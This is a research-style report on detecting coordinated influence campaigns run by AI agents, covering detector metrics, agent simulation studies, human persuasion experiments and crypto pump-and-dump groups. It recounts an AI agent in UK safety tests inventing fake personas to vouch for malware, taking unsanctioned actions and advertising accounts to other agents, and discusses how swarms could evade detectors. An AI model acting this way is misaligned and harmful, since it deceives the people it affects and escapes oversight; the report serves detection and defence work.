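# Detecting coordinated influence by many AI agents on human decision-makers

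## What coordinated influence is and how a detector is judged

Coordinated influence is the attempt to change a decision through several voices that look independent but follow one plan. A campaign is a set of accounts that pushes one message towards one aim in this way. Its target is a decision-maker, such as a regulator, a board member, an investor, or a volunteer who decides what goes into a piece of software. People have run such campaigns with hired commenters and fake accounts for years. AI agents are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps and can act, for example by posting messages. They lower the cost of a campaign, since its organiser can have one agent write under many names or give many agents the same brief.

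Research on detection grew quickly after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers on coordination in social media and found little agreement on what "coordination" means. As a result, a detector built on one definition can flag people who do not count as coordinated under another.

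### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the maintainer of myNetwork, an open-source program for scanning computer networks, received a proposed code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The change contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed it and posted a warning on the project's page. The account that had submitted the change replied that he was wrong. A second account, claiming to be Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, also said the update was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Reuters (2026) reconstructed the exchange from archived messages and emails. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the supposedly independent review.

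One AI agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, had invented these people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the agent on a cybersecurity challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", but he checked his suspicion with a chatbot and did not drop it. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

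AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though in others the agent misbehaved despite correct instructions. The events were few and the conditions unusual, so AISI could not say how likely such conduct is elsewhere. It also could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

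Counting by account, the malware led two to one. The second endorsement added no evidence because whoever controlled the first account had also written it, but nothing on the page showed this.

### What counts as coordination

Two actors are dependent when knowing what one does makes it easier to predict what the other will do. Coordination is dependence that comes from a shared plan, instruction or controller, or from the actors adjusting to one another. Several other things also make actors behave alike, and a detector has to distinguish coordination from all of them.

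The most ordinary reason for similar actions is a common cause. Twenty customers may complain to a bank on the same morning because they have all read the same news story, or twenty applicants may send letters with the same turns of phrase because they all used the same writing assistant. In both cases the actions are alike, but the people have no shared plan and have not reacted to one another.

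Imitation is harder to classify. Someone who sees a popular hashtag and repeats it depends on the people who used it earlier, and Mannocci and colleagues count viral trends of this kind as coordination without orchestration. A narrower definition works better for a decision-maker. Under it, one-way copying of something public is imitation, and actors coordinate only when they respond to each other or follow a common plan. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a campaign may start a trend with fifty accounts it controls and leave the rest to strangers, who imitate the campaign but aren't part of it.

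Open collective action is coordination, and it is often legitimate. In January 2021, retail investors organised on Reddit to buy GameStop shares against hedge funds that had bet on a fall. Unions, fan clubs and neighbourhood groups regularly do similar things. Unlike participants in covert influence, they don't pretend to be strangers to one another. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. Activists can coordinate under their own names, while a person with one fake account is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. Protesters in the Arab Spring were inauthentic in this sense because they hid their identities for fear of reprisals, but Mannocci and colleagues consider them largely harmless.

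Some cases do not fit any category well. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away. The accounts were real and the organising was public, but the campaign staff got a false picture of demand. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against it under its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which required fake accounts at the centre of the operation and an aim to mislead.

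The myNetwork case raises a different difficulty because a single agent ran all the accounts and, strictly speaking, one actor cannot coordinate with itself. It is usual to treat each account as an actor and the agent as their shared controller, because the maintainer dealt with accounts and accounts are what a detector can observe. Ten accounts run by one agent can leave much the same traces as ten agents following one instruction, but the difference matters when somebody has to find and stop whoever is responsible. The July tests also included separate agents working together. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered collaboration to others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. According to AISI, later agents found the accounts and used them.

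### Why a detector measures dependence and not intent

A detector works from records of who posted or shared what, aimed at whom, and when. Mannocci and colleagues point out that actors can misrepresent themselves and conceal their aims, whereas their actions are usually visible. Most detection methods therefore measure how similarly different accounts behave and look for similarity that separate people would rarely produce. This approach assumes that legitimate users show some individuality in what they do online (*Beyond Disinformation*, 2026).

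The threshold for suspicious similarity should come from a null model, a calculation of how much similarity would arise by chance if the accounts acted independently. Mannocci and colleagues found that the field still lacks well-defined null models and often relies on rules of thumb fitted to one platform or task. One of the operational definitions they collected, from Pacheco and colleagues, is "surprising lack of independence". This describes well what a detector can establish, provided that someone has calculated how much similarity to expect by chance.

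In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They defined a coordination episode as at least *k* different agents performing the same kind of action on the same post or comment within Δ minutes. If *k* were 5 and Δ were 10, for example, five agents under one controller who commented on a post within ten minutes would meet the definition, and so would five unconnected agents who happened to comment on the same piece of breaking news in that time. The definition doesn't require a plan or deceit, and Mukherjee and colleagues say explicitly that coordination in their sense doesn't imply malicious intent.

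Intent is hard to establish even with far better access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for AISI, examined the agent's written reasoning and replayed the incident in simulation. The model often described the maintainer as simulated, but its grounds were weak. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such assistants keep the same file. In many replays it continued the attack under conditions where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people. These are simulated replays, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. Even so, investigators who could read the model's reasoning had trouble establishing what it believed its targets were,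 and a detector that sees only public posts has no chance of doing so.

Examining messages one at a time is not enough to detect coordinated influence. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites evidence that people recognise AI-written text with only 50 to 52 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In the paper's own simulations, adding 80 agents shifted the overall balance of opinion, although individual messages looked organic, as if they belonged to no campaign. Even a perfect test for AI authorship would not reliably identify coordinated influence, because many honest people write with an AI assistant and one person can run several fake accounts by hand.

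### Why independence matters

Dependence is worth finding even when nobody has lied, because it changes how strong the evidence is when messages agree. Suppose a regulator thinks the odds that a product is dangerous are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Ten letters arrive saying it is dangerous. Each letter is weak evidence because it is only 1.5 times as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe.

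If the ten writers reached their views independently, the regulator may multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

0.1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 × 57.7 ≈ 5.8

Odds of 5.8 to 1 are a probability of about 85 percent. If all ten letters come from one source, the other nine repeat what the first has already contributed, and the factor applies once:

0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

That is a probability of about 13 percent. Exactly the same letters would give a probability of 25 percent if they came from three independent sources, and 43 percent if they came from five.

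The 13 percent is a generous estimate because it assumes that the single source knows something about the product. If the source is a competitor who would have sent the ten letters whether or not the product was dangerous, the letters are not evidence of danger, and the probability stays at 9 percent.

Even a small suspicion of coordination greatly weakens the evidence from the letters. Suppose each independent writer would call the product dangerous with probability 0.6 if it were and 0.4 if it were not, which gives the factor of 1.5, and would otherwise write to call it safe. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that one source, no better informed than any single writer, dictated all ten letters. Ten independent writers would all say "dangerous" only about 6 times in 1,000 even if the product were dangerous, while dictated letters always agree. Ten letters calling the product dangerous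 therefore raise the probability of dictation from 1 percent to about 87 percent, and the probability that the product is dangerous is about 23 percent instead of 85 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people who thought the product safe would have written too. If only worried people write, ten independent letters would be expected to agree.

Messages with an honest common cause should be discounted in much the same way as coordinated ones. If ten sincere people write to a regulator because of one newspaper article, and know nothing beyond it, their letters provide no more evidence than the article does. A detector that cannot determine intent is therefore still useful for weighing evidence, but it is much less adequate for deciding whether to suspend an account or accuse its owner.

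The discount also applies only to questions of fact. Officials reading public comments on air quality in California, for example, may want to know how many residents object to a rule. They can count every real person who signed a form letter, because each signature records a separate person's preference. The danger for them is counting signatures that no real person gave.

### How to score a detector

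Suppose a platform examines 1,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to a campaign and 950 are organic. A detector flags 60 accounts, of which 40 belong to the campaign and 20 are organic.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all examined accounts that belong to the campaign | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| False positive | An organic account that the detector flags | 20 accounts |
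| False-positive rate | Share of organic accounts that the detector flags | 20 of 950, or 2.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of campaign accounts that the detector flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| AUC | Probability that the detector ranks a random campaign account above a random organic one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | An AUC of 0.95 means the right order in 95 of 100 such pairs |

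A detector with a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent can still be wrong about one in three of the accounts it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that get flagged, while one in three is the share of flagged accounts that are innocent. The gap between the two figures widens as campaign accounts become rarer among those examined, so readers need the base rate to interpret a reported false-positive rate.

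Most detectors score each account and flag those above a chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUC summarises the ranking across all cut-offs, which is convenient for comparing methods, but it does not measure how many innocent people a platform will wrongly flag at the cut-off it uses.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 in the example. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), for instance, compares its own detector with three earlier ones by their F1 scores over 32 campaigns. But detectors with the same F1 can make different errors. A detector with 80 percent precision and 67 percent recall has the same F1 as the one above, but it flags fewer innocent people and misses more of the campaign. That makes it better for suspending accounts. A maintainer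 who only wants a prompt to look again at a suspicious thread may prefer the detector with higher recall.

All of these measures require knowing which accounts belong to the campaign. Most labelled data come from information operations, which are covert campaigns that a platform has attributed to a state or another organiser. Platforms disagree about what qualifies. Google and Twitter both reported accounts from Spamouflage, a propaganda effort against the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement, as part of an influence or information operation. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Reddit judged the material low-quality and one-sided but not a breach of its rules. Campaigns that no platform found are either missing from the data or labelled "organic". When researchers generate labels by rule instead, a high score may show little more than agreement with the rule. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that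 their own labels are not verified truth.

The choice of test data can also inflate a detector's score. If researchers split accounts or posts at random into a training set and a test set, parts of the same episode can land in both, so the detector is tested partly on episodes it was trained on. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones, or testing on communities absent from the training data, is harder and closer to real use, where organisers change their habits.

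### Three kinds of signal

Detectors use three kinds of evidence of dependence. Network signals come from accounts that repeatedly act on the same things, for example by sharing the same links or promoting the same posts. Timing signals come from accounts that repeatedly act at nearly the same time. Content signals come from accounts whose messages match in wording or meaning. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulated testbed modelled on Telegram channels, treats as an open question how much coordination can be recovered by comparing meanings once a campaign has paraphrased or translated its messages.

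All three rely on repetition, but the dispute over myNetwork had little of it, just a few messages from invented users about a single proposed change.

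## How several AI agents come to push one message

AI agents can converge on one message in four ways: a planner gives each agent a role, the agents know who their teammates are and help them, they share a goal without knowing of one another, or they copy whatever they see succeed. One campaign can use all four. Each leaves a different kind of dependence among the agents' recorded actions, and only central planning requires sending orders during the campaign.

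### The routes and their traces

Central planning is the most familiar arrangement. *IO Factory* (2026), a framework for simulating AI-run influence campaigns, uses it. Its main experiments placed 1,000 campaign agents under "manager guidance" among 10,000 simulated civilians. They compared 13 of these runs with 13 matched runs that had no campaign. One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions.

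Accounts that take orders from one planner tend to change behaviour at the same time. If the planner decides to stop attacking a product's price and start attacking its safety, dozens of accounts switch subject that day. The group is harder to detect when accounts have different roles. One may write reviews while a second vouches for the reviewer and a third reposts them both, so their behaviour has little in common except that they keep appearing around the same targets.

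Agents that know who their teammates are can support them without orders, by following them, reposting them and praising their comments. Their activity then shows them favouring one another more than a shared interest in the subject would explain. Language models seem suited to this, because *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that how readily they conform depends on the identity of the group around them. But friends and colleagues favour one another too, so the pattern reveals a group but does not prove that the group is running a campaign.

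A common goal leaves the least distinctive trace. An organiser can give fifty agents the same brief without telling any of them about the others. Their accounts will make similar arguments and use similar hashtags, but they need not follow or reply to one another. The agents are still coordinated, because they all act on one instruction, but their posts can look just like those of fifty people who happen to share an opinion.

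Agents may also write alike without sharing a goal, because they run on the same model. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents describe the same abstract shape in random pairs over 40 rounds. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions already resembled one another far more than the people's did, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shared training. A detector that compares agents with people writing unaided may therefore flag two agents as coordinated even when they work for unrelated owners. Comparing them with other users of the same model would be fairer.

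When agents copy what succeeds, one post attracts attention first, and other accounts then publish versions of it. All the frontier models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed to other participants' answers, though hardly at all when the suggested answer was far from their own. Ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

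Agents can express agreement even when most of them have been given private objections. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80 percent of the agents in a discussion a private objection to the policy under debate and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In groups of ten the conformity rate was 64.7 percent, and larger groups showed no significant trend. Since the prompt told the agents to fit in, the result reflects obedience as well as social pressure. Still, a decision-maker who read only the public discussion would overestimate support for the policy.

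Agents do more than imitate when they adjust to one another, for example when each reposts what its teammates have already reposted. Human users also copy popular posts, so a detector should check whether an account copies whatever is popular or mainly what one small group has posted.

### A simulation of three arrangements

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements on a simulated social network modelled on X. Ten agents ran a campaign for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's view and half against it. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

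Each run lasted 50 steps. At every step an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others, and could then post, comment, repost, like or follow. The arrangements differed in what the ten campaign agents knew:

- **Common goal:** each agent knew the objective but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates:** the prompt also listed the names of the other campaign agents.
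- **Collective planning:** every five steps the agents also met in a private channel, reviewed how their posts had done and proposed three recommendations each. A separate agent merged the proposals into five ranked strategies and sent these back to the group.

Orlando and colleagues measured how closely the campaign agents were linked by density, the share of possible links within the group that exist, where a link is a comment or a repost. They measured how similarly the agents behaved by comparing the meaning of their posts (text similarity) and which posts two agents reposted (repost similarity).

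| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective planning | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to fellow campaign agents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of comments that went to fellow campaign agents | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Density of links within the group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Text similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Repost similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

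Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as agents that planned together. The density of links within the group rose to 0.89 in both cases. The gap was larger for repost similarity, which rose by 0.07 over the common-goal arrangement when agents planned together but by only 0.03 when they knew their teammates.

Agents given only a common goal were already far from independent. They directed 82 percent of their reposts to fellow campaign agents, who made up 9 of the 49 other accounts. If they had reposted at random from equally active accounts, that share would have been about 18 percent. Their posts were also much more alike than those of the organic agents, and telling them their teammates' names raised that similarity by only 0.01. The shared brief and hashtag probably explain most of this, since an agent looking for posts to amplify would at first find the hashtag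 only in its teammates' posts.

The experiment behind the central result cannot separate the effect of knowing who one's teammates are from the effect of being told to work with them. According to the main text, no arrangement included explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the common-goal prompt.

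The simulation has other limits, most of which Orlando and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each arrangement only three times, too few to test the differences in network links for statistical significance. Their significance tests for text and repost similarity compare many pairs of posts or agents, but pairs from the same run are not independent, so those tests probably overstate the certainty. With ten campaign agents, few links are possible, so density soon approaches its maximum. They also used only one model and one hashtag.

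Organic agents, the simulated audience, reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75 times when the campaign agents had a common goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they planned collectively. But organic agents commented about equally often in all three cases, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience.

Even with these reservations, the simulation shows why a search for communication between agents can miss coordination. The agents that knew their teammates had no private channel. They read one another's public posts and acted on them, and one agent explained that it wanted to repost a message "because it has already gained engagement from several teammates". An investigator looking for private messages between these accounts would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the accounts were independent. The evidence of coordination was in the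 prompts, which only the organiser would hold, and in the public pattern of who reposted whom. Private messages that assign roles would be strong evidence of a campaign, but their absence does little to rule one out. In the AI Security Institute's July tests, later agents similarly used accounts that an earlier one had advertised in public.

### The forecast of AI swarms

The simulated campaign agents made little effort to look different from one another. In their planning sessions, several urged the group to use "shared key phrases". In their *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect real campaigns to become harder to recognise. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt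 to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Much of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues argue that one operator could run thousands of personas and make communities that normally disagree appear to agree. Varied writing and irregular posting times would help the personas evade detectors that look for copied text and synchronised activity. Over months, the personas might shift a community's language and norms. The authors describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave.

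The article's observed examples are more modest. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" has duplicated articles across hundreds of web domains that attract few human readers, apparently so that web crawlers will feed them to language models. None of these examples meets the article's definition of a swarm.

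The article quantifies the effects of only one campaign, the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had little visible success. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would not capture. They use the case to illustrate that human-run operations are expensive and slow, limits that AI could overcome. Their argument is reasonable, but the case does not show that a faster and cheaper operation would have persuaded more people.

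Based on their forecast, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run detectors for statistically unlikely coordination and submit them to public audits. Users could choose to see labels on posts that probably came from a swarm, and a network of research groups and other organisations would pool evidence of incidents. The detectors would look at coordination and the origin of accounts, so that nobody has to rule on whether a post is true. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms. They concede that activity in genuine grassroots movements often comes in bursts too, and that attackers could train swarms to imitate it. They aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, since they do not expect to prevent them all.

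### What several agreeing agents do to people

Experiments with human participants give a better idea of how far agreement among agents can sway a decision. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) assigned people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed the results for 93 participants. Every group heard the same arguments regardless of the number of agents. Where there were several agents, they took turns presenting the arguments.

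When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents together moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent left participants 0.16 points further from its side. Five agents had no significant advantage over one, perhaps because that much pressure provoked resistance. The number of agents mattered on only one of the two topics, and each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

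Participants who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree, but they did not report giving more weight to what the agents said as evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself. If so, these participants were roughly right not to treat each agent as an independent source, but some of them still changed their minds.

The results differ when a question has a correct answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or the outcome of a speed date. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs. Adding advisers did not consistently make people rely on them more, but unanimity among the advisers did. In the income task, participants whose first answer conflicted with a panel of three changed it 84 percent of the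 time if the panel was unanimous and 44 percent if one adviser dissented.

That deference could lead participants to abandon correct answers. When they had the right answer and the panel's majority was wrong, they kept their answer in 60 percent of cases if the panel was split, but in only 21 percent if it was unanimous. The pattern was weaker in the other two tasks. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels of five were highly accurate. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. It arose wherever the advisers happened to agree, so the unanimous cases may also have differed from the others in difficulty.

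Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how agreement developed among three agents that chatted with 127 participants. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, a single opponent gradually won over the other two. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions faster and by more when the agents were unanimous from the start, a medium to large difference (0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations). But this measure includes movement in either direction, and the evidence for movement towards the agents was weaker. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

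Gradual agreement left people more confident at the end than a lone dissenter did. Lee and Lee suggest that it can feel like accumulating evidence, even without new information. But when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that the agents were working together and held more firmly to their original view, so a campaign with clumsy agents can backfire.

An agent can also help a campaign by pretending to be part of the audience. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) assigned 480 people to conversations in which an AI argued for healthier eating. Some conversations included a second AI, which posed as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. Participants' attitudes changed more when it then accepted the argument, and less when it stayed unconvinced. The persuader and the listener play different roles and use different words, so a detector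 that looks for matching messages could easily miss the connection between them.

People may be swayed by agreement even when it carries no information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. The AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed its advice more often, while visible disagreement made no difference to their decisions. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

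A study by Chen and colleagues of groups that mixed people and AI agents suggests that agents can steer people without trying to. The groups had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape, and the agents had no message to promote. Yet where agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7 percent of the words in its final descriptions. Agreement in these groups was 23.1 percent weaker than in groups of people alone. Where agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement was strong again, but it had formed around the agents' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but gradually adopted it. The task had low stakes, so the result may not extend to firmly held opinions.

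Song and colleagues, Tsuchiya and Baba, and Mishra and colleagues all told their participants that they were hearing from AI. In a covert campaign, the agents pose as people. Someone who discounts agreement among AIs because they may share a source has less reason to do so when the agents seem to be human strangers. These experiments may therefore underestimate the effect of a covert campaign, though none of them tested this.

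### When the audience is simulated too

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports some much larger shifts, but in language models standing in for people. Its simulation gave 200 models the profiles of real Reddit users and added 80 agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Opposition to capitalism ended 33.2 percentage points higher than in a run without those 80 agents, and opposition to abortion 12.5 points higher. On feminism the increase was only 0.5 points, a result the introduction omits when it gives the range of effects as 12.5 to 33.2 points.

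The simulated shifts in opinion could outlast the campaign. On abortion, withdrawing the agents after round 10 left opposition only 1 point above the level without a campaign, while withdrawing them after round 30 left it 5.5 points above. If real audiences behaved this way, a platform that detected a campaign late could remove every account without undoing the campaign's effect.

There is good reason to doubt that LLMs accurately simulate how people change their opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded the opinions of 391 people in the UK before and after they read Reddit comments, and had six models predict each person's response. The models changed position more often than people did, though in smaller steps. They did best when given a person's real starting opinion, and the belief simulation did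 start from real users' stances. But it ran for 50 rounds, and Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up over many rounds.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the six models with a clear directional bias, and it also had the largest average error. Orlando and colleagues used it for all their agents, so the spread of their hashtag is weak evidence of how a real audience would respond. This problem affects their findings about the campaign agents less, because a real AI campaign would also use models as agents.

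In the belief simulation, 5 or 20 agents did not detectably affect a population of 200, but 40 did. Wider reach could make up for smaller numbers. In a separate population of 50, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. The threshold of 40 does not apply to a campaign aimed at one decision-maker. The three agents in the experiment by Song and colleagues spoke directly to one person, and a campaign against a software maintainer or a regulator may likewise need only a few accounts.

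## How pump-and-dump groups work and how they are detected

In a pump-and-dump, someone buys an asset, drives up its price by promotion or organised buying, and sells to later buyers. Cryptocurrency pumps are useful for studying coordinated influence because their organisers recruit strangers in open chat groups and give them written instructions, while the exchanges record every trade. Researchers can compare the instructions with the trades almost second by second. With most influence campaigns, they have only the messages and must infer who gave the instructions and whether anyone acted on them.

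Most of the detail comes from two studies. For *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) joined more than 100 groups between July 2017 and January 2021 and followed them daily. They found 902 pumps in the message histories of the 20 groups they studied most closely. In *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, Xu and Livshits (2018) traced 412 pumps organized on the messaging app Telegram, and a later version of the paper extends the data to February 2019. Pumps have since moved to other exchanges. Cryptopia, the exchange that hosted half of the 412 pumps, closed in May 2019. *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2025) found recent activity mainly on LATOKEN, XT and Poloniex.

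### One pump from start to finish

An organiser first opens a Telegram channel, where only the owner can post, or a Discord server. The largest group that La Morgia and colleagues found, Big Pump Signal, peaked in January 2018 at more than 200,000 members on Telegram and 250,000 on Discord. Its members could get announcements earlier by recruiting others. Five recruits gave a member a one-second lead over the lowest rank, 40 gave four seconds and 250 gave ten. Some other groups sold early access for 0.01 to 0.1 bitcoin, about $310 to $3,100 at January 2021 prices.

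The administrators choose the coin and keep it secret. They occasionally let members vote on the hour or the exchange, but La Morgia and colleagues never saw a vote on the coin. Administrators prefer coins that hardly anybody trades, because a little buying moves the price a long way. More than half of the targeted coins traded less than $10,000 in total across all exchanges in the 24 hours before the pump. In 35 percent of the pumps that Xu and Livshits traced, the same coin had already been pumped on the same exchange.

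Administrators know the coin in advance, so they can buy before everyone else. In a reasonably active market they buy slowly, since a sudden rise would alert other traders. In a very thin market they may buy in the last few seconds before the announcement, which annoys members because they then have to buy at a higher price. If the price moves too soon, it can spoil the plan. Xu and Livshits reproduce messages from several channels that called off a joint pump in its final minutes because of "weird movements" in the coin.

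A pump that Xu and Livshits reconstructed trade by trade shows the next stages most clearly. On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels, the largest with 12,333 members, organised the buying of BVB on the exchange Cryptopia. BVB was a dormant coin, supposedly made by and for supporters of the football club Borussia Dortmund. Members knew the exchange and the time, 19:30 GMT, but not the coin. Before a pump, administrators usually send countdowns and tell members to buy fast and hold. They often close the discussion rooms so that nobody can spread doubt. The BVB channels then published the coin's name in a distorted image, which is hard for trading software to read.

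The first channel named BVB at 19:30:04. Somebody bought within a second, and Xu and Livshits suspect they used software. The price peaked after 18 seconds of buying, at more than three times its starting level. The slowest channel published the name at 19:30:23, too late for anyone relying on it to profit. Three and a half minutes after the start, the price was below its starting level.

Few members took part. The episode produced 322 trades, although the announcement had 1,376 views and the channels had more than 10,000 members. Buyers initiated purchases worth 1.06 bitcoin, roughly $6,000, while sellers initiated sales worth 0.58 bitcoin, which suggests that many buyers still held the coin after the collapse. The size of a group's audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people act. Across the pumps in the study, prices rose slightly less when the announcement had more views.

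While the price rises, members try to get outsiders to buy. They post about the coin on Twitter, on Reddit and in the coin's own chat groups without mentioning the pump. Some spread invented news. La Morgia and colleagues collected messages claiming that Nvidia had put $50 million into Gridcoin and that Goldman Sachs was offering a coin called Platinumx to its investors. An outsider may see a rising price, several strangers discussing the coin and encouraging news, and treat them as three separate reasons to buy, even though all three come from one group.

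Administrators profit most reliably. Xu and Livshits estimate that they made about 200 bitcoin, or $1.1 million, from 348 pumps, an average return of 18 percent. Because the exchange data don't identify traders, they assumed that administrators bought at the price just before the pump and sold everything as the price rose. Other participants together lost about as much as the administrators gained. Ordinary members know that they are joining a fraud and hope to sell to someone slower, but higher-ranked members buy before them. In one Big Pump Signal operation, buying peaked at about 65 bitcoin in the nineteenth second of the trading record and again at 26 bitcoin two seconds later. La Morgia and colleagues attribute the first peak to VIPs and the second to ordinary members. Someone, probably the administrators, was already selling by the first peak. One sale was for more than 4 bitcoin at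 41 percent above the starting price.

### Promotion beyond the pump groups

In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up!* (posted in September 2026, ahead of its 2027 conference publication), Moura, Paoletti and colleagues searched for pumps without starting from known pump groups. They used prices for about 17,000 coins and more than 20 million messages sent between July 2021 and July 2022 in 14,499 public Telegram channels on all subjects.

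Moura and colleagues counted each coin's daily mentions and flagged days with far more mentions than the surrounding days, which produced 9,799 bursts. For each burst, they compared the coin's price and trading volume in the 90 minutes before and after the day's first mention. They then discarded movements that bitcoin and dollar-pegged coins shared, since those probably had a market-wide cause. This left 120 events. They classed 47 as candidate pump-and-dumps because the price lost more than 70 percent of its gain or trading volume fell to less than 30 percent of its peak. They classed the other 73 as "sustained market reactions".

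The median message came 4.3 minutes before the price peak in the candidate pumps and 14.5 minutes after it in the sustained reactions. The two sets of messages differed much less in wording. They shared many of their most common phrases and did not differ significantly on six measures of persuasive and urgent language. Most of the channels involved dealt with US news or religion, and fewer than a tenth with cryptocurrency. In the candidate pumps, the price rose by an average of 10 percent over about 15 minutes, and someone who bought at the peak and held lost 15 percent.

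These timings are weaker evidence of organised promotion than they appear, because nobody has confirmed that the 47 events were pumps. A message sent before the peak may also be a reaction to the start of the rise. For example, one sample message from the candidate pumps is an alert that Ravencoin had already risen 14.81 percent. The starting point of each comparison is also uncertain, because the first mention of a much-discussed coin may come hours before the burst. Still, the study suggests that searching only pump groups will miss much of the promotion that outsiders see.

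### Who starts a pump and who passes it on

In *PERSEUS*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the organisers. They call a channel that starts and directs a campaign a mastermind, and a channel that relays its messages an accomplice. They also distinguish two kinds of pump. In a time-pump, such as the one on BVB, everybody buys at an appointed moment. In a crowd-pump, the message gives a price range for buying and a series of prices for selling, so followers can act over hours or days. Fu and colleagues found that crowd-pumps were much more common and designed their system for them.

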